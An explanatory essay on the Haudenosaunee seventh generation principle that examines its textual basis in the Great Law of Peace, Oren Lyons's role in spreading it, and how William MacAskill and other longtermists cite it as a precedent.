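# The Haudenosaunee seventh generation principle as a precedent in longtermist arguments

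## What are the seventh generation principle and longtermism?

The seventh generation principle is the rule that leaders should judge a decision by its effects on people seven generations from now. People usually trace it to the Great Law of Peace, the oral constitution of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, a union of Indigenous nations based in what is now New York State. Older English sources call it the Iroquois League. Some philosophers who think the far future matters a great deal morally, most notably William MacAskill, cite the tradition as an early statement of concern for people not yet born. The written passage they quote refers only to "coming generations", and the source of the number seven is disputed.

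### The Confederacy and its council

The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations founded the Haudenosaunee Confederacy. The Tuscarora, retreating from war further south, joined in 1722. The nations meet in a Grand Council of fifty chiefs. According to the Confederacy's own account, *Confederacy Structure*, these chiefs represent the clans of every nation.

Each of the forty-nine clan mothers holds a chief's title and chooses the man who will bear it. She presents him to her nation, then to its "brother" nation, then to the rest of the Council. He holds the title for life, but if she thinks he is not acting for the benefit of the people, she warns him, and if he carries on, she removes him by taking away the deer antlers that symbolize his office. The fiftieth chief, the presiding Tadodaho (Adodarho in many older texts), has no clan mother. The Onondaga chiefs choose him after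 hearing the advice of all the clan mothers. Women cannot be chiefs, which David Newhouse, a great-grandson of one of the men who first wrote the law down, called "problematic" when he spoke to the Ontario broadcaster TVO.

Council debate follows a fixed order. The Onondaga, who keep the council fire, open the meeting with thanks to the earth and the Creator and announce the issue. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs reach a view first and pass it across the fire to the Oneida and Cayuga. When those two nations have decided, the question returns to the Mohawk and Seneca for confirmation. It then goes to the Onondaga, who confirm an agreed decision or settle a disagreement. The Onondaga may object to an agreed plan only if they believe it breaks the Great Law. The Tuscarora have no voice of their own in the Council and raise matters through the Cayuga.

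A widely quoted written version of the law, whose opening clauses appear in World History Commons' *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations*, has further checks. The Mohawk chiefs sit in three parties, one of which only listens to the other two and points out errors, and the Council may not pass a measure against a Mohawk protest. All these checks slow decisions, and the aim is consensus rather than a majority. According to EBSCO's analysis of *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations*, the Council existed mainly to keep the nations of one mind and to coordinate their dealings with outsiders, so it was not a national legislature.

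The Haudenosaunee Grand Council still meets. In a statement that the *Two Row Times* published as *Haudenosaunee Grand Council reiterates position on elected councils*, the chiefs repeated that they regard the elected councils imposed on Haudenosaunee communities as an attempt to do away with traditional government. A philosopher who cites the Great Law is therefore citing the constitution of a working government, whose members can explain it themselves.

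### The age of the Confederacy

Estimates of when the Haudenosaunee Confederacy was founded range from about 1000 BCE to about 1600 CE, because some people date it from oral tradition and others from archaeological finds.

The most exact date proposed for the founding is the afternoon of 31 August 1142. In *A Sign in the Sky*, Mann and Fields (1997) looked for an eclipse to fit a tradition that the sun went dark while the Seneca were deciding whether to join. They also checked the date statistically, using a Mohawk tradition that thirty-three men had held the office of Tadodaho by 1534. If their terms averaged about twenty years, like the reigns of European monarchs, they would span some 650 years, give or take 250, and the founding would fall between 634 and 1134. Terms as long as those of US Supreme Court justices would put it between 854 and 1184, and terms as long as those of popes between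 1134 and 1384. 1142 is within the last two ranges and eight years after the first. The eclipse dates other scholars had proposed, 1451 and 1536, are outside all three.

*Can a Myth Be Astronomically Dated?* (Henige 1999) criticizes both the eclipse evidence and the statistics. The eclipse appears in only one testimony, probably collected no earlier than about 1900, and two nineteenth-century writers who described the founding council in some detail didn't mention an eclipse. In their statistics, Mann and Fields left out popes who reigned for less than a year, which lengthens the average. They also quoted a chief who counted 145 holders of the office by 1994. Subtracting the first 33 leaves 112 men for the 460 years after 1534, or about four years each. At that rate, the first 33 would date the founding only to around 1400.

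The Haudenosaunee themselves also disagree on the date of the founding. Mann and Fields report that "Keepers", their term for recognised oral historians, place it anywhere between 1000 BCE and 1390 CE. A committee of chiefs arrived at the later date in 1900 by counting back through family lines. Henige found that in 1887 John Buck, an Onondaga fire keeper, put the founding even later, during the European settlement of New York.

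Archaeologists tend to date the Confederacy's founding late. Kuhn and Sempowski (2001), in *A New Approach to Dating the League of the Iroquois*, measured fifteen chemical elements in pottery and smoking pipes from Mohawk and Seneca sites. The pottery gave them a local baseline for each area, so they could identify pipes that had come from elsewhere. Mohawk pipes first appear among the Seneca between 1590 and 1605, and since smoking was part of diplomacy, Kuhn and Sempowski take this as a sign of a new peace between the two nations. Fortified towns are a second clue, because everyone agrees that the Confederacy's purpose was to end a period of war. *Archaeology* magazine's *Direct Dating of New York Settlements Offers New Timeline* (2020) describes radiocarbon work that moves the shift to larger, fortified communities at some sites from the mid-fifteenth century to between about 1550 and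 1600. Mann and Fields had answered arguments of this kind by saying that people in the region also built palisades between 800 and 1300, and that the sixteenth-century ones were a defence against Europeans.

The claim that the Confederacy was founded on an exact day in 1142 probably has to be abandoned. But the pipes date the last step in its formation, which Kuhn and Sempowski call the "final coalescence" of the five nations, and earlier pacts between neighbours might have left no trace in them. Henige himself accepts that nobody can rule out an early founding. Even on the latest of the archaeologists' dates, the Confederacy is more than four hundred years old, though this does not establish the age of any particular rule in its law.

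### How the Haudenosaunee keep the Great Law

For centuries the law was not written down. The Pluralism Project's *Haudenosaunee Iroquois Religion and Politics* describes how skilled orators recited it, using belts of wampum to help them remember. Wampum is purple and white shell beads, and a belt's pattern stands for part of the story or a treaty. One well-known belt has a white pine at its centre for the Onondaga and the council fire, with two squares on each side for the other four founding nations.

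Mann and Fields say Keepers first made deliberate efforts to write the law down in the late nineteenth century, when many of the belts had been destroyed or lost to thieves and collectors and the people who knew the law feared it would die with them. Seth Newhouse wrote a version in 1885. A committee of chiefs produced another in 1900, and Chief John Arthur Gibson dictated two more, in 1899 and 1912. These texts differ, and what English readers take to be the Great Law depends largely on which versions happened to be published and when. The anthropologist Arthur Parker published a Newhouse version in 1916, while Gibson's 1912 version was not published until 1992.

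The recitals continue, and *The Walrus*, a Canadian magazine, published a reporter's account of one in August 2019 at Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community across the St Lawrence from Montreal. The recital lasted nine days and was the seventh in a yearly series that began in 2013. Robert Brown spoke in Oneida for five or ten minutes at a time, followed by an interpreter in English, with wampum belts on the tables in front of them. Most of the recital was a story in which the Peacemaker, Deganawida, travels among nations at war with a message of peace, joins with the grieving Hiawatha, and wins over the tyrant Thadodaho by making him the highest-ranking chief. The rules for clan mothers, chiefs and consensus come near the end. In the reporter's summary, they include an instruction to the chiefs to consider the effects of their decisions for seven future generations.

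The reporter's summary is decent evidence of how people tell the law now, but much weaker evidence of Brown's exact words, and no evidence of what an orator would have recited in 1700. The reporter, who belongs to the Secwepemc and St'át'imc peoples, took no notes during the sessions out of respect for the hosts, wrote only at night, and had also been following along in a printed book on the law.

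### Longtermism

MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford, coined the word "longtermism" in about 2017. MacAskill defined it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, as the view that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time".

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill bases longtermism on three claims: future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives better. The philosopher Krister Bykvist called these claims "innocent-looking" in a review of the book.

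The argument for the first claim relies mostly on examples. In the Next Big Idea Club's summary of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child later cuts herself on the pieces, leaving them there is equally wrong whether this happens next week or in a hundred years. MacAskill accepts that people may give extra weight to their family, their friends and those who have helped them, and claims only that future people matter significantly.

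The second claim is arithmetic. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity does the same and its population stays at its present size, about eighty trillion people are still to come, or ten thousand for each person now alive. If people live on Earth for as long as it stays habitable, which MacAskill puts at five hundred million years, there will be a million future people for each person now alive. These are not forecasts, but even a modest chance of a very long future makes the expected number of future people enormous. A 10 per cent chance of lasting five hundred million years adds fifty million years to humanity's expected survival.

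Critics challenge the third claim most strongly, since nobody can foresee most of the effects of an action even a century ahead. MacAskill's reply begins with cases where people plainly do affect the distant future. Natural processes will take hundreds of thousands of years to clear fossil-fuel carbon dioxide from the air, and on a medium emissions path, sea level will be ten to twenty metres higher in ten thousand years. Beyond such cases, longtermists look for opportunities to make sure that civilisation survives and to change its course for the better while it lasts, for instance by changing its values.

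Strong longtermism holds that positively influencing the long-term future is *the most important* moral priority of our time, while plain longtermism holds that it is one among several. A plain longtermist can think that poverty today has an equal claim on public money, but a strong longtermist thinks the far future generally comes first when the two conflict. When the interviewer at 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill why the future should not be the overwhelming priority, he answered that longtermism comes in a variety of strengths. The difference matters for anyone who appeals to an old tradition of care for descendants, because such a tradition may fit the weaker view well without supporting the stronger one.

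Much longtermist work concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent world dictatorship would also count. Ord lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence among the possible causes. Longtermists focus on these risks because of the numbers in the second claim. If survival would bring eighty trillion more people into being, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth eighty million lives in expectation. This calculation assumes that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject.

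### What an appeal to precedent can do

Moral precedents don't have the binding force that court rulings can have. In the late eighteenth century about three-quarters of the world's people lived under some form of forced labour, and the long acceptance of slavery did not make it right. A philosopher who cites a centuries-old constitution to support a moral claim seems to be doing one of three things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

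A philosopher may cite the seventh generation principle to show that concern for distant generations is not new, in reply to people who suspect it is a fashion or the hobby of one small movement. This argument needs a secure date for the principle itself, because the age of the Confederacy does not establish the age of the principle. The principle must also express the same concern for distant generations, not just use similar words.

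A more ambitious aim is to show that different cultures reached the idea separately. If peoples with different religions and economies came to the same conclusion, it is less likely to be a local prejudice. But their agreement counts for much less if they influenced each other, and by the time the Great Law was written down, its keepers had lived alongside Europeans for well over two centuries. Henige lists literacy, Christianity and political pressure among the things that alter oral traditions, and thinks the founding story may have begun to take shape only around 1800. The agreement may also arise simply because people everywhere raise children, and they may care about their own descendants without having any view about strangers a million years from now.

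Or the philosopher may want to show that an institution has put the idea into practice, so that nobody can dismiss it as unworkable. MacAskill blames the neglect of future people partly on elections, because the unborn cannot vote and politicians therefore have little reason to think about them. A Haudenosaunee chief, who serves for life and answers to a clan mother, is free of that particular pressure. For this purpose, though, the wording of the law matters less than the Council's decisions. The philosopher would need cases in which the Council chose differently because of people who would live long afterwards.

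## Is the seventh generation rule in the Great Law of Peace?

The written version of the Great Law that people usually quote doesn't mention a seventh generation, but it does include a duty to future people. This duty is in Law 28, which describes how a new chief takes office. He hands over four strings of wampum as a pledge to live by the law and act justly. The chiefs on the opposite side of the council fire then crown him with deer antlers and tell him to be patient, forget self-interest, and listen when his nephews and nieces warn him that he is going wrong. Finally, they tell him to have "always in view not only the present but also the coming generations", including people whose faces are still "beneath the surface of the ground".

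Future people have a prominent place here, since the words are part of the ceremony that makes a man a chief. The duty has no end date, but it also specifies no number of generations. Readers can check this in *About the Iroquois Constitution*, where Gerald Murphy put all 117 laws online for free copying. The word "seven" occurs only in Laws 24 and 28, which both say that a chief's skin must be "seven spans" thick (roughly a metre and a half), which means proof against anger and criticism.

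Two other laws mention later generations, again without a number. Law 57 compares the five nations to five arrows tied in a bundle and requires them to work together "for the interest of future generations". Law 61 describes what to do if a calamity threatens the generations "rising and living". The longest period given as a number is in Law 55, under which the nations meet every five years and ask each other whether they still want the union. If any of them will not renew its pledge, the Great Law dissolves.

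### How Law 28 reached print

Editors supplied the numbering of the laws and some of their wording. Parker (1916) explains in *The Constitution of the Five Nations* that two manuscripts were found in 1910 on the Six Nations reserve in Ontario. Seth Newhouse had written one in what Parker called "Indian English". Albert Cusick, an Onondaga-Tuscarora from New York and an authority on the law, then spent more than a month correcting it. Newhouse had divided the laws into three sections and linked each law to a belt or string of wampum. The passage about the arrows was the fifteenth string of a section called "The Tree of the Long Leaves", and it became Law 57 in the printed edition.

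Scholars have long argued about how faithful the Newhouse text is. Parker reports that Newhouse deliberately cut every reference to the Long House, the image of the Confederacy as several families under one roof. Some older chiefs had told him that the term now belonged to the religion of Handsome Lake, a prophet whose teaching dates from about 1799. Newhouse also petitioned the Canadian government to recognise the Confederacy as a legal entity, which may have given him a reason to make an oral tradition look like a code of statutes. The council on his own reserve never formally endorsed his version.

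The chiefs of that council compiled the other manuscript, which Parker printed in the same bulletin. John Gibson, who also dictated his own versions, was one of the chiefs who reviewed and corrected it. In this text the Peacemaker tells the chiefs that their skin must be "seven spreads of the hands" thick, again meaning that they must be patient. Future people appear mostly as grandchildren. The chiefs throw their weapons into a chasm under an uprooted tree so that their grandchildren will never see them again, and if the chiefs quarrel, their grandchildren will fall into poverty. The Peacemaker also says that the Confederacy will last "from generation to generation and as long as the sun shines" if its leaders guard it carefully. The time horizons in these passages are therefore either short or unlimited, and none is seven generations.

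The legend that came with Newhouse's laws contains another version of the duty. When the Peacemaker installs the first chiefs, he tells them never to consider their own interests but to work for the people and for "the generations not yet born".

The number seven is missing from both manuscripts, which is fair evidence that it was not a fixed part of the speech to a new chief in Ontario around 1900, but much weaker evidence about what chiefs were teaching at Onondaga in New York. The two manuscripts are not fully independent, since both came from one reserve in Ontario and Cusick reviewed both. Newhouse cut the Long House and could have cut other things too, but he had a known reason for that cut and no obvious reason to remove a seventh generation. The speech is where one would expect to find such a rule, and Cusick, who knew the New York traditions, did not add it.

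The written record also includes more than Parker's bulletin. Anyone claiming that no written version has the rule would have to check Gibson's long 1912 dictation and modern studies such as *Kayanerenkó:wa* (2018) by Williams, who has worked on Haudenosaunee and other Indigenous rights for forty years as a lawyer, negotiator and historian.

### Oren Lyons and the seventh generation

The rule was in print by 1980, in Oren Lyons's essay *An Iroquois Perspective*. Lyons has been a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation since 1967, looking after a clan's customs and history and representing it in council. He wrote that relating every decision to the welfare of the seventh generation to come was "one of the first mandates given us as chiefs". He then asked where today's leaders were taking that generation and what it would have when it arrived.

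Lyons has repeated the rule to larger and larger audiences. In *Oren Lyons the Faithkeeper* (1991), a television interview with the journalist Bill Moyers, he said that chiefs in council must think first of the seventh generation, before their own generation or themselves. Lyons (1992) told the United Nations General Assembly that Haudenosaunee leaders had instructions "to make every decision on behalf of the seventh generation to come". In his 2004 lecture *The Ice is Melting*, he recalled that the head of the 1992 UN conference on environment and development had asked him to explain the instruction and then closed a speech to the world's governments with it. Lyons (2011) said again in *Scanno*, at Pace University, that the chiefs' mandate is to serve the seventh generation.

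Other Indigenous groups took up the wording. The Protecting Mother Earth Conference's *Bemidji Statement on Seventh Generation Guardianship* (2006) opens with a quotation about "the first mandate". The quotation is so close to the 1980 essay that it probably comes from Lyons, directly or at second hand.

The fullest version is in the 2004 lecture. There the Peacemaker tells the chiefs not to think of themselves, their families or their own generation when they sit in council, but to decide on behalf of the seventh generation coming. In the legend that Parker printed, the Peacemaker also tells the chiefs to put their own interests aside and then work for people who do not yet exist. The main difference is that Lyons says "seventh" where the older text has "not yet born". Because the two versions are otherwise similar, Lyons was probably passing on the same instruction rather than making up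 a new one. It is much less clear when the number entered it. Onondaga speakers may always have told it that way, or somebody may have added the number in the twentieth century.

The 1980 essay gives only the latest possible date for the rule's origin. Lyons presented the rule as something that chiefs receive, so people were presumably saying it before he published it, and an earlier printed use may well exist. One obvious place to look for it is the papers from a 1977 meeting in Geneva, which Lyons attended with Indigenous leaders from across the Americas and described as Indigenous people's first visit to the United Nations. Another is the early records of the Seventh Generation Fund, a Native American organisation, which might show when and why it chose its name.

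Evidence from before 1900 would be far more valuable, and it is reasonable to hope for some. Parker points out that French explorers and colonial historians wrote down speeches containing extracts from the law. In 1755, for example, the Mohawk leader known as King Hendrick quoted the passage about the bound arrows to the British official William Johnson, so that image is at least 130 years older than Newhouse's 1885 manuscript. A colonial record of a speech about the seventh generation would similarly show that the rule is at least as old as the speech.

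### Peter Wood's suspicion of a modern myth

Many people know the phrase from Seventh Generation, a Vermont company that sells nappies and washing-up liquid. Its president, Jeffrey Hollender, explained the name to the magazine *Fast Company*. He said a Native American woman who worked there knew the words of the Great Law and thought they suited the company's mission. In his version, the law requires every deliberation to take account of the impact of decisions "on the next seven generations".

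Peter Wood, in *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, tells this story and then invites readers to look for those words in the Great Law, where they do not appear. Wood, who writes for the National Association of Scholars, an American group often critical of campus politics, suggests that the employee may have misremembered the line about a chief's seven-span skin, or that someone may have made the saying up. He suspects "a modern myth disguising itself as ancient Native American lore".

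A longer form of the saying gives some support to the idea of a slip of memory. It holds that people must consider the seventh generation even if doing so requires skin as thick as the bark of a pine. Wood found this version on Wikipedia, where the only source was Hollender himself. Law 28 also mentions thick skin and future generations in a single speech, but it uses the number seven to describe the skin. The saying, which applies the number to the generations and compares the skin to bark, looks very much like a garbled memory of Law 28.

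Misquotations of the Great Law are common. Murphy began his research after reading that the Iroquois constitution opened with "We the people, to form a union", and he never found that sentence either.

But a mistake at the company cannot be the origin of the rule, because Lyons was writing about the seventh generation in 1980 and the company dates only from the late 1980s. Someone could have made the same mistake earlier, though there is no evidence that anyone did. Wood mentions Lyons only in passing, for the Moyers interview, as one of the contemporary Native Americans willing to "sign on to the myth". Herodotus wrote that the Persians debated every important matter twice, once drunk and once sober, and Tacitus told the same story about the Germans. Wood compares the rule to this story to argue that writers like to credit strangers with interesting customs. This is a reasonable suspicion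 about Hollender, but it doesn't fit Lyons, who was describing his own council.

Wood also wrote that he had no access to his library and "can't go digging for the answer". He left open whether the belief existed before European contact, and allowed that there might be a real tradition, perhaps among the Haudenosaunee. His essay gives good reason not to print the company's sentence as a quotation from the Great Law, but much weaker evidence that the rule was invented.

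There are good replies to the stronger charge. Because the Great Law is oral, a rule can be missing from a transcript and still be part of what chiefs teach. Chiefs also have the authority to say what their duties are. When Lyons says that chiefs receive this instruction, he is reporting on the office from the inside, so he is a far better source than a company president repeating what an employee said. At the 2019 recital at Kahnawà:ke, a reporter heard an instruction about seven future generations, which suggests that the teaching is not unique to Lyons or the Onondaga.

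Law 16 also lets the chiefs vote to add a provision when conditions call for one, and they call such a provision "Added to the Rafters". A rule about the seventh generation could therefore be fairly recent and still be a proper part of the law. There seems to be no record of a vote to add one, but informal teaching can change without a vote.

The replies make a good case that the rule is a genuine Haudenosaunee teaching now and has been since at least 1980, but they do not show that anyone taught it in 1900, let alone before Europeans arrived. Lyons dates the instruction to a thousand years ago, but he gives the same date for the Peacemaker and the whole of the law. He told Moyers that the founding might have been one or two thousand years ago, and replied "It doesn't matter" when Moyers suggested that it might have been even longer ago.

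The rule's age may well not matter to a chief, who is bound by it because he has it from his own people, but it does matter to a philosopher who cites the rule as an old precedent. The general duty to the unborn was certainly in writing by 1910, when the manuscripts came to light, and may be much older. The evidence for the number seven dates from about 1980.

### Three ways to count seven generations

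Even people who accept the rule disagree about what it means. The usual reading counts forward from the present to the seventh generation to come, which is about 175 years at twenty-five years to a generation. Wood similarly speaks of 150 years or so. In the 2004 lecture, however, Lyons explained that the Haudenosaunee mean "seven lifetimes" and count a generation as eighty years, which comes to 560 years. Counting back 560 years from 2004 gives 1444, before Columbus crossed the Atlantic. The literal reading can therefore vary by a factor of three or more, depending on what counts as a generation.

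Some people count both ways and put themselves in the middle, with three generations behind them and three ahead. The rule then extends into the future only as far as great-grandchildren, some of whom a person might live to meet, or about seventy-five years past one's own lifetime. This reading gives equal weight to what people owe their ancestors and what they owe their descendants, and it is popular in writing about consumerism and the environment. Lyons's statements show little sign of it. He looks both backwards and forwards, but over the full seven generations each way. He told Moyers that he was the seventh generation himself, because "seven generations ago, those people were looking out for me".

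Or "seven" may be a figure of speech for everyone who will ever come after. The Haudenosaunee texts lend this reading some support because they use the number freely. In the legend that Parker printed, the tyrant Adodarhoh has seven crooks in his body, and Hiawatha loses seven daughters and then sits in a village for seven days. A chief's skin is described as seven spans thick, which is not meant literally. The texts also use words for time loosely. When the nations promise the Peacemaker an answer "tomorrow", they mean in a year. Lyons says that a day can be a day, a year or a hundred years.

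Lyons, however, describes the rule as something the chiefs try to carry out, which is a difficulty for this reading. When the council at Onondaga meets, he says, "we actually do try to see seven generations ahead". He adds that the view is "pretty murky", and that he once thought he could see that far but no longer does. These remarks suggest that he is describing a real attempt to look ahead, since people don't usually report how well they can see when they are speaking figuratively.

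The literal and figurative readings may be closer than they look, since the count starts again with every generation. Lyons told Moyers that each generation makes sure that "seven generations is coming all the time". On this reading, the rule never expires, although the people following it at any one time look only a few centuries ahead. Law 28 is a better source for someone who wants a Haudenosaunee text with no limit, because it mentions the unborn without specifying a number of generations.

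## How do MacAskill and other longtermist writers use the principle?

MacAskill cites the Haudenosaunee in a four-sentence paragraph in the first chapter of *What We Owe the Future*. Just before it, he argues that distance in time is like distance in space, so people matter even if they live thousands of years from now. He then points out that people often already act as if they agreed, such as when they build museums and bridges to last for generations or repeat a proverb about old men planting trees whose shade they will never sit in. The Haudenosaunee paragraph extends this point from everyday habits to whole cultures. MacAskill writes that concern for future generations is "common sense across diverse intellectual traditions".

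MacAskill names only the Haudenosaunee tradition there. He calls the Great Law a "centuries-old oral constitution" and quotes Law 28 on keeping the coming generations in view. He then says that Lyons "phrases this in terms of a 'seventh-generation' principle" and quotes the 1980 essay, ending with the question Lyons says the chiefs consider: "will this be to the benefit of the seventh generation?" MacAskill leaves out Lyons's remark that this is one of the first mandates given to chiefs. Someone who knows only the book would therefore take the principle for a general moral outlook, when Lyons was describing a duty of the chiefs' office.

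### Does MacAskill's wording survive the doubts about the principle's origin?

In the end notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill cites "Constitution of the Iroquois Nations 1910" for the law and page 173 of Lyons's essay for the principle. The first title matches the online text Murphy prepared, not Parker's edition, which came out in 1916 under a different name. Murphy introduced the laws as the original constitution "as best it can be reconstructed from legend and spoken history".

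MacAskill doesn't repeat that caution, although he is careful about old sources elsewhere in the notes. He says people sometimes call the proverb about the trees ancient Chinese or ancient Greek, but its origin is unknown. He also says the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school of thought, considered a large population good but didn't discuss population ethics in the sense that interests him. He could have added a similar note explaining that the quoted English text of the Great Law dates from around 1900, not from the founding of the Confederacy.

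Most of MacAskill's wording is accurate. He credits the number seven to Lyons and never says, as the president of the Seventh Generation company mistakenly did, that it is in the Great Law. Two phrases are slightly misleading. "Centuries-old" describes the constitution, but readers will naturally assume that the quoted sentence is just as old. "Phrases this" implies that Lyons was restating the clause in Law 28. He was probably restating the duty in that clause, but whether the number came from there is unproven.

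The link between the clause and the number is easy to overstate. *Τι χρωστάμε στο μέλλον* (MacAskill, 2025), the Greek translation of the book's second edition, has Lyons explaining that the seventh generation principle underlies the clause, which is a claim about what the law means. The English says only that Lyons puts the idea in those terms. The Greek also omits the word "oral", calling the Great Law simply the Confederacy's age-old charter.

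These doubts do little damage to MacAskill's argument. He wants to show that people outside modern philosophy care about future generations, and a teaching that chiefs give today is good evidence of that, whatever its age. The doubts would matter much more if he had claimed that the Haudenosaunee reached the idea before anyone else, or without outside influence. He comes closest to claiming the latter with the word "diverse", but the Haudenosaunee example alone can't show that many traditions agree.

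### The premise that the citation supports

MacAskill uses the principle to support his claim that future people count. He does not use it to argue that there could be very many of them, an argument he bases on how long mammal species last and how long the Earth will stay habitable. Directly after quoting Lyons, he qualifies the principle's force by writing that someone who grants that future people count can still ask how much weight to give their interests. He allows extra weight for special relationships and for debts to people who have helped us.

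MacAskill says in the main text that future people do not benefit anyone alive today in the way that contemporaries do. He responds in a note that people now living have gained a great deal from their predecessors, including crops, medical knowledge and legal systems, so perhaps they should "pay it forward". Lyons made a similar point when he told Moyers that people seven generations ago were looking out for him. MacAskill uses the Haudenosaunee as evidence that people care about the future, but he does not connect them with this reason for caring.

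They are also missing from his examples of people who set out to influence the distant future and succeeded. He names Horace and Shakespeare, who both predicted that their poems would outlive them, and Thucydides, who wrote his history "to last for ever". He also cites founders of the United States. John Adams thought the institutions they were making might last for thousands of years. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with part to be paid out after a century and the rest after two. By 1990 Boston's gift was worth nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's $2.3 million.

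The Haudenosaunee Confederacy seems an obvious addition to this list. Even by the latest founding date archaeologists propose, it is well over a century older than the US Constitution, and in the chiefs' version of its founding, the Peacemaker says it can last as long as the sun shines. To use it this way, MacAskill would need evidence of what the founders intended, and the surviving accounts of their words date from long after the founding. But this would have been a more ambitious use of the precedent, because it would have been relevant to whether people can deliberately shape the long-term future, not only to whether they should care about it.

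### Shorter versions of the same case

MacAskill changes the claim slightly in his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, where he writes that "various intellectual and religious traditions" support the importance of leaving a good world for future generations. He gives the clause about coming generations as his example and calls it a crucial insight, but he mentions neither Lyons nor the number seven. This version is easier to defend historically, since everything in it comes from the written law. But he also relies more on the tradition here, because he cites Haudenosaunee law as some support for the belief, whereas in the book he uses the Haudenosaunee to show that the belief is widespread.

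MacAskill leaves the Haudenosaunee out of his *New York Times* essay, *The Case for Longtermism*. He keeps the broken bottle on the hiking trail and the claim that concern for future people is common sense, then goes straight on to how society neglects them. Later he writes that people who act carefully now could build a better future for "our great-grandchildren, and their great-grandchildren in turn", and so on for hundreds of generations. The great-grandchildren of one's great-grandchildren are six generations away, one fewer than Lyons's number, which MacAskill doesn't mention.

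The essay's argument would lose none of its steps without the citation, which suggests that the citation is there as an illustration. The agreement of a council of chiefs is unlikely to persuade a reader who rejects MacAskill's bottle example, and is unnecessary for one who accepts it. But the citation can reassure someone who suspects that the whole idea is an eccentricity of Oxford philosophers.

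Some readers give the principle a bigger role than MacAskill does. A review on *Time* magazine's partner site opens with the "Native-American 'seventh-generation' approach" and says that such thinking is at the core of the book. That is a fair description of the book's premise, but it could easily mislead someone about the rest, since the main recommendations concern things like engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence.

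In the preface to the second edition, MacAskill also changes his definition of longtermism, bringing it closer to the Great Law. Since the book first came out, he writes, he has described longtermism as the view that people should be doing much more to protect the interests of future generations. He prefers this definition because it replaces the abstract "long-term future" with the people he is concerned about. As a practical target, he proposes that rich countries spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on things that clearly benefit future generations, such as preparing for pandemics and making AI safe. A chief who has taken the pledge in Law 28 could accept the new definition without having a view on how long humanity will last, though he might still disagree about the spending.

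### Longtermists who do without the Haudenosaunee

Other longtermists introduce the subject in other ways. In his foreword to *The Long View*, a collection of essays edited by Cargill and John (2021), Ord describes ten thousand generations of humanity, each inheriting culture and institutions from its parents and passing them on with small improvements. The editors' introduction begins with the first conscious animals, half a billion years ago, and looks ahead to the last stars. Neither piece mentions the Haudenosaunee or a seventh generation.

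The first chapter of the collection, by Natalie Cargill, is about the "moral circle", the line between those whose interests count and those whose interests do not. She credits much of the circle's growth to a few philanthropists and activists, such as the eighteenth-century prison reformer John Howard. In the introduction, the editors summarise her conclusion as a call for philanthropists to expand the circle to include future generations. This seems to conflict with MacAskill's claim that concern for future generations is already common sense across traditions. They could both be right if people agree that the unborn matter but ignore them in practice, which is roughly MacAskill's view. In that case, the useful lesson from the Haudenosaunee would be how a society acts on that belief, which MacAskill does not discuss in the passage.

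*Introduction to longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the view is not "entirely new" and builds on a long history of concern for future generations. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped to found, which tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. A critic of the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) complained on the same forum that longtermists have a public relations problem and that the collection does not appear to address it. Longtermists have a practical reason to cite the Haudenosaunee principle, as well as a philosophical one, because a short rule from a living tradition is far easier to explain to the public than an estimate of how many trillions of people will live in the future.

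### The complaint that old ideas are repackaged as new

Some people on the forum think longtermists take too much credit. One critic argued that caring about everyone who will be born in the next hundred years is a mainstream view, which perhaps 90 per cent of people would accept. Families have always tied grandparents to grandchildren, and many cultures work hard to hand down their stories and moral principles. The critic saw a danger of something like plagiarism when philosophers present such old ideas as their own discoveries without properly acknowledging their sources.

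The person replying doubted the 90 per cent figure and guessed that agreement is far lower, even about people who will be born fifty years from now. Neither of them had looked for surveys. The person replying also argued that even if everyone accepts the premises of longtermism, people may not have worked out what follows from them, and that could be the new part.

MacAskill divides the credit in much the same way. He calls his premises simple and says he doesn't think they are particularly controversial, but he adds that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". By quoting the Great Law and Lyons, and giving a reference for each, he answers the charge of plagiarism as far as the premise goes. (The critic acknowledged that he cites the Haudenosaunee.)

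The citation is a weaker answer to the wider complaint that a history has not been properly acknowledged. A reader learns from the four sentences that the Haudenosaunee had the idea, but not that their chiefs say they try to apply it in council. Shorter versions of the case also include less acknowledgement, with two quotations in the book, one in the summary and none in the newspaper essay. Lack of space may fully explain this, but someone who knows longtermism only from the newspaper essay would not know that anyone had thought of it before.

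### Future Design

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist, heard about the principle on a visit to the United States, found it extraordinary, and took it as a model for making decisions. He went on to create a movement called Future Design. In its basic method, some people in a discussion speak for people who are not yet born. They argue as someone who will have to live with the decision, and the others have to reach an agreement with them.

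Many people believe that Haudenosaunee councils used to include a spokesperson for descendants seven generations ahead. Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) 'Longtermism'* (2023) repeats this story, but supports it only with the phrase "It is said". Under Law 28, by contrast, every new chief takes on the duty to the coming generations. A council can outvote or ignore a single spokesperson. When all the members share the duty, there is no separate advocate to overrule, but it is also easier for everyone to neglect the duty.

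Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and colleagues (2017), a team that included Saijo, tested the spokesperson method in a laboratory experiment, *Negotiating with the Future*. They put students in Japan into groups of three and had each group choose between two sums of money. Taking the larger sum reduced the amounts offered to the next group, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. In some groups, one member was assigned to represent those who would come later. Of the groups with a representative, 60 per cent chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 28 per cent of those without one.

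This is a large difference for such a minor change, and it is some evidence that appointing someone to speak for future people can alter what a group decides. But part of the effect may come from the instructions. When an experimenter tells one student to speak for later groups, all three can guess which choice the experimenter is interested in, and going along with it costs them only a little money. The students also knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group. By contrast, Lyons says that the chiefs' view of the seventh generation is murky, and a council deciding about a forest or a treaty has to argue about what the consequences will be before it can weigh them.

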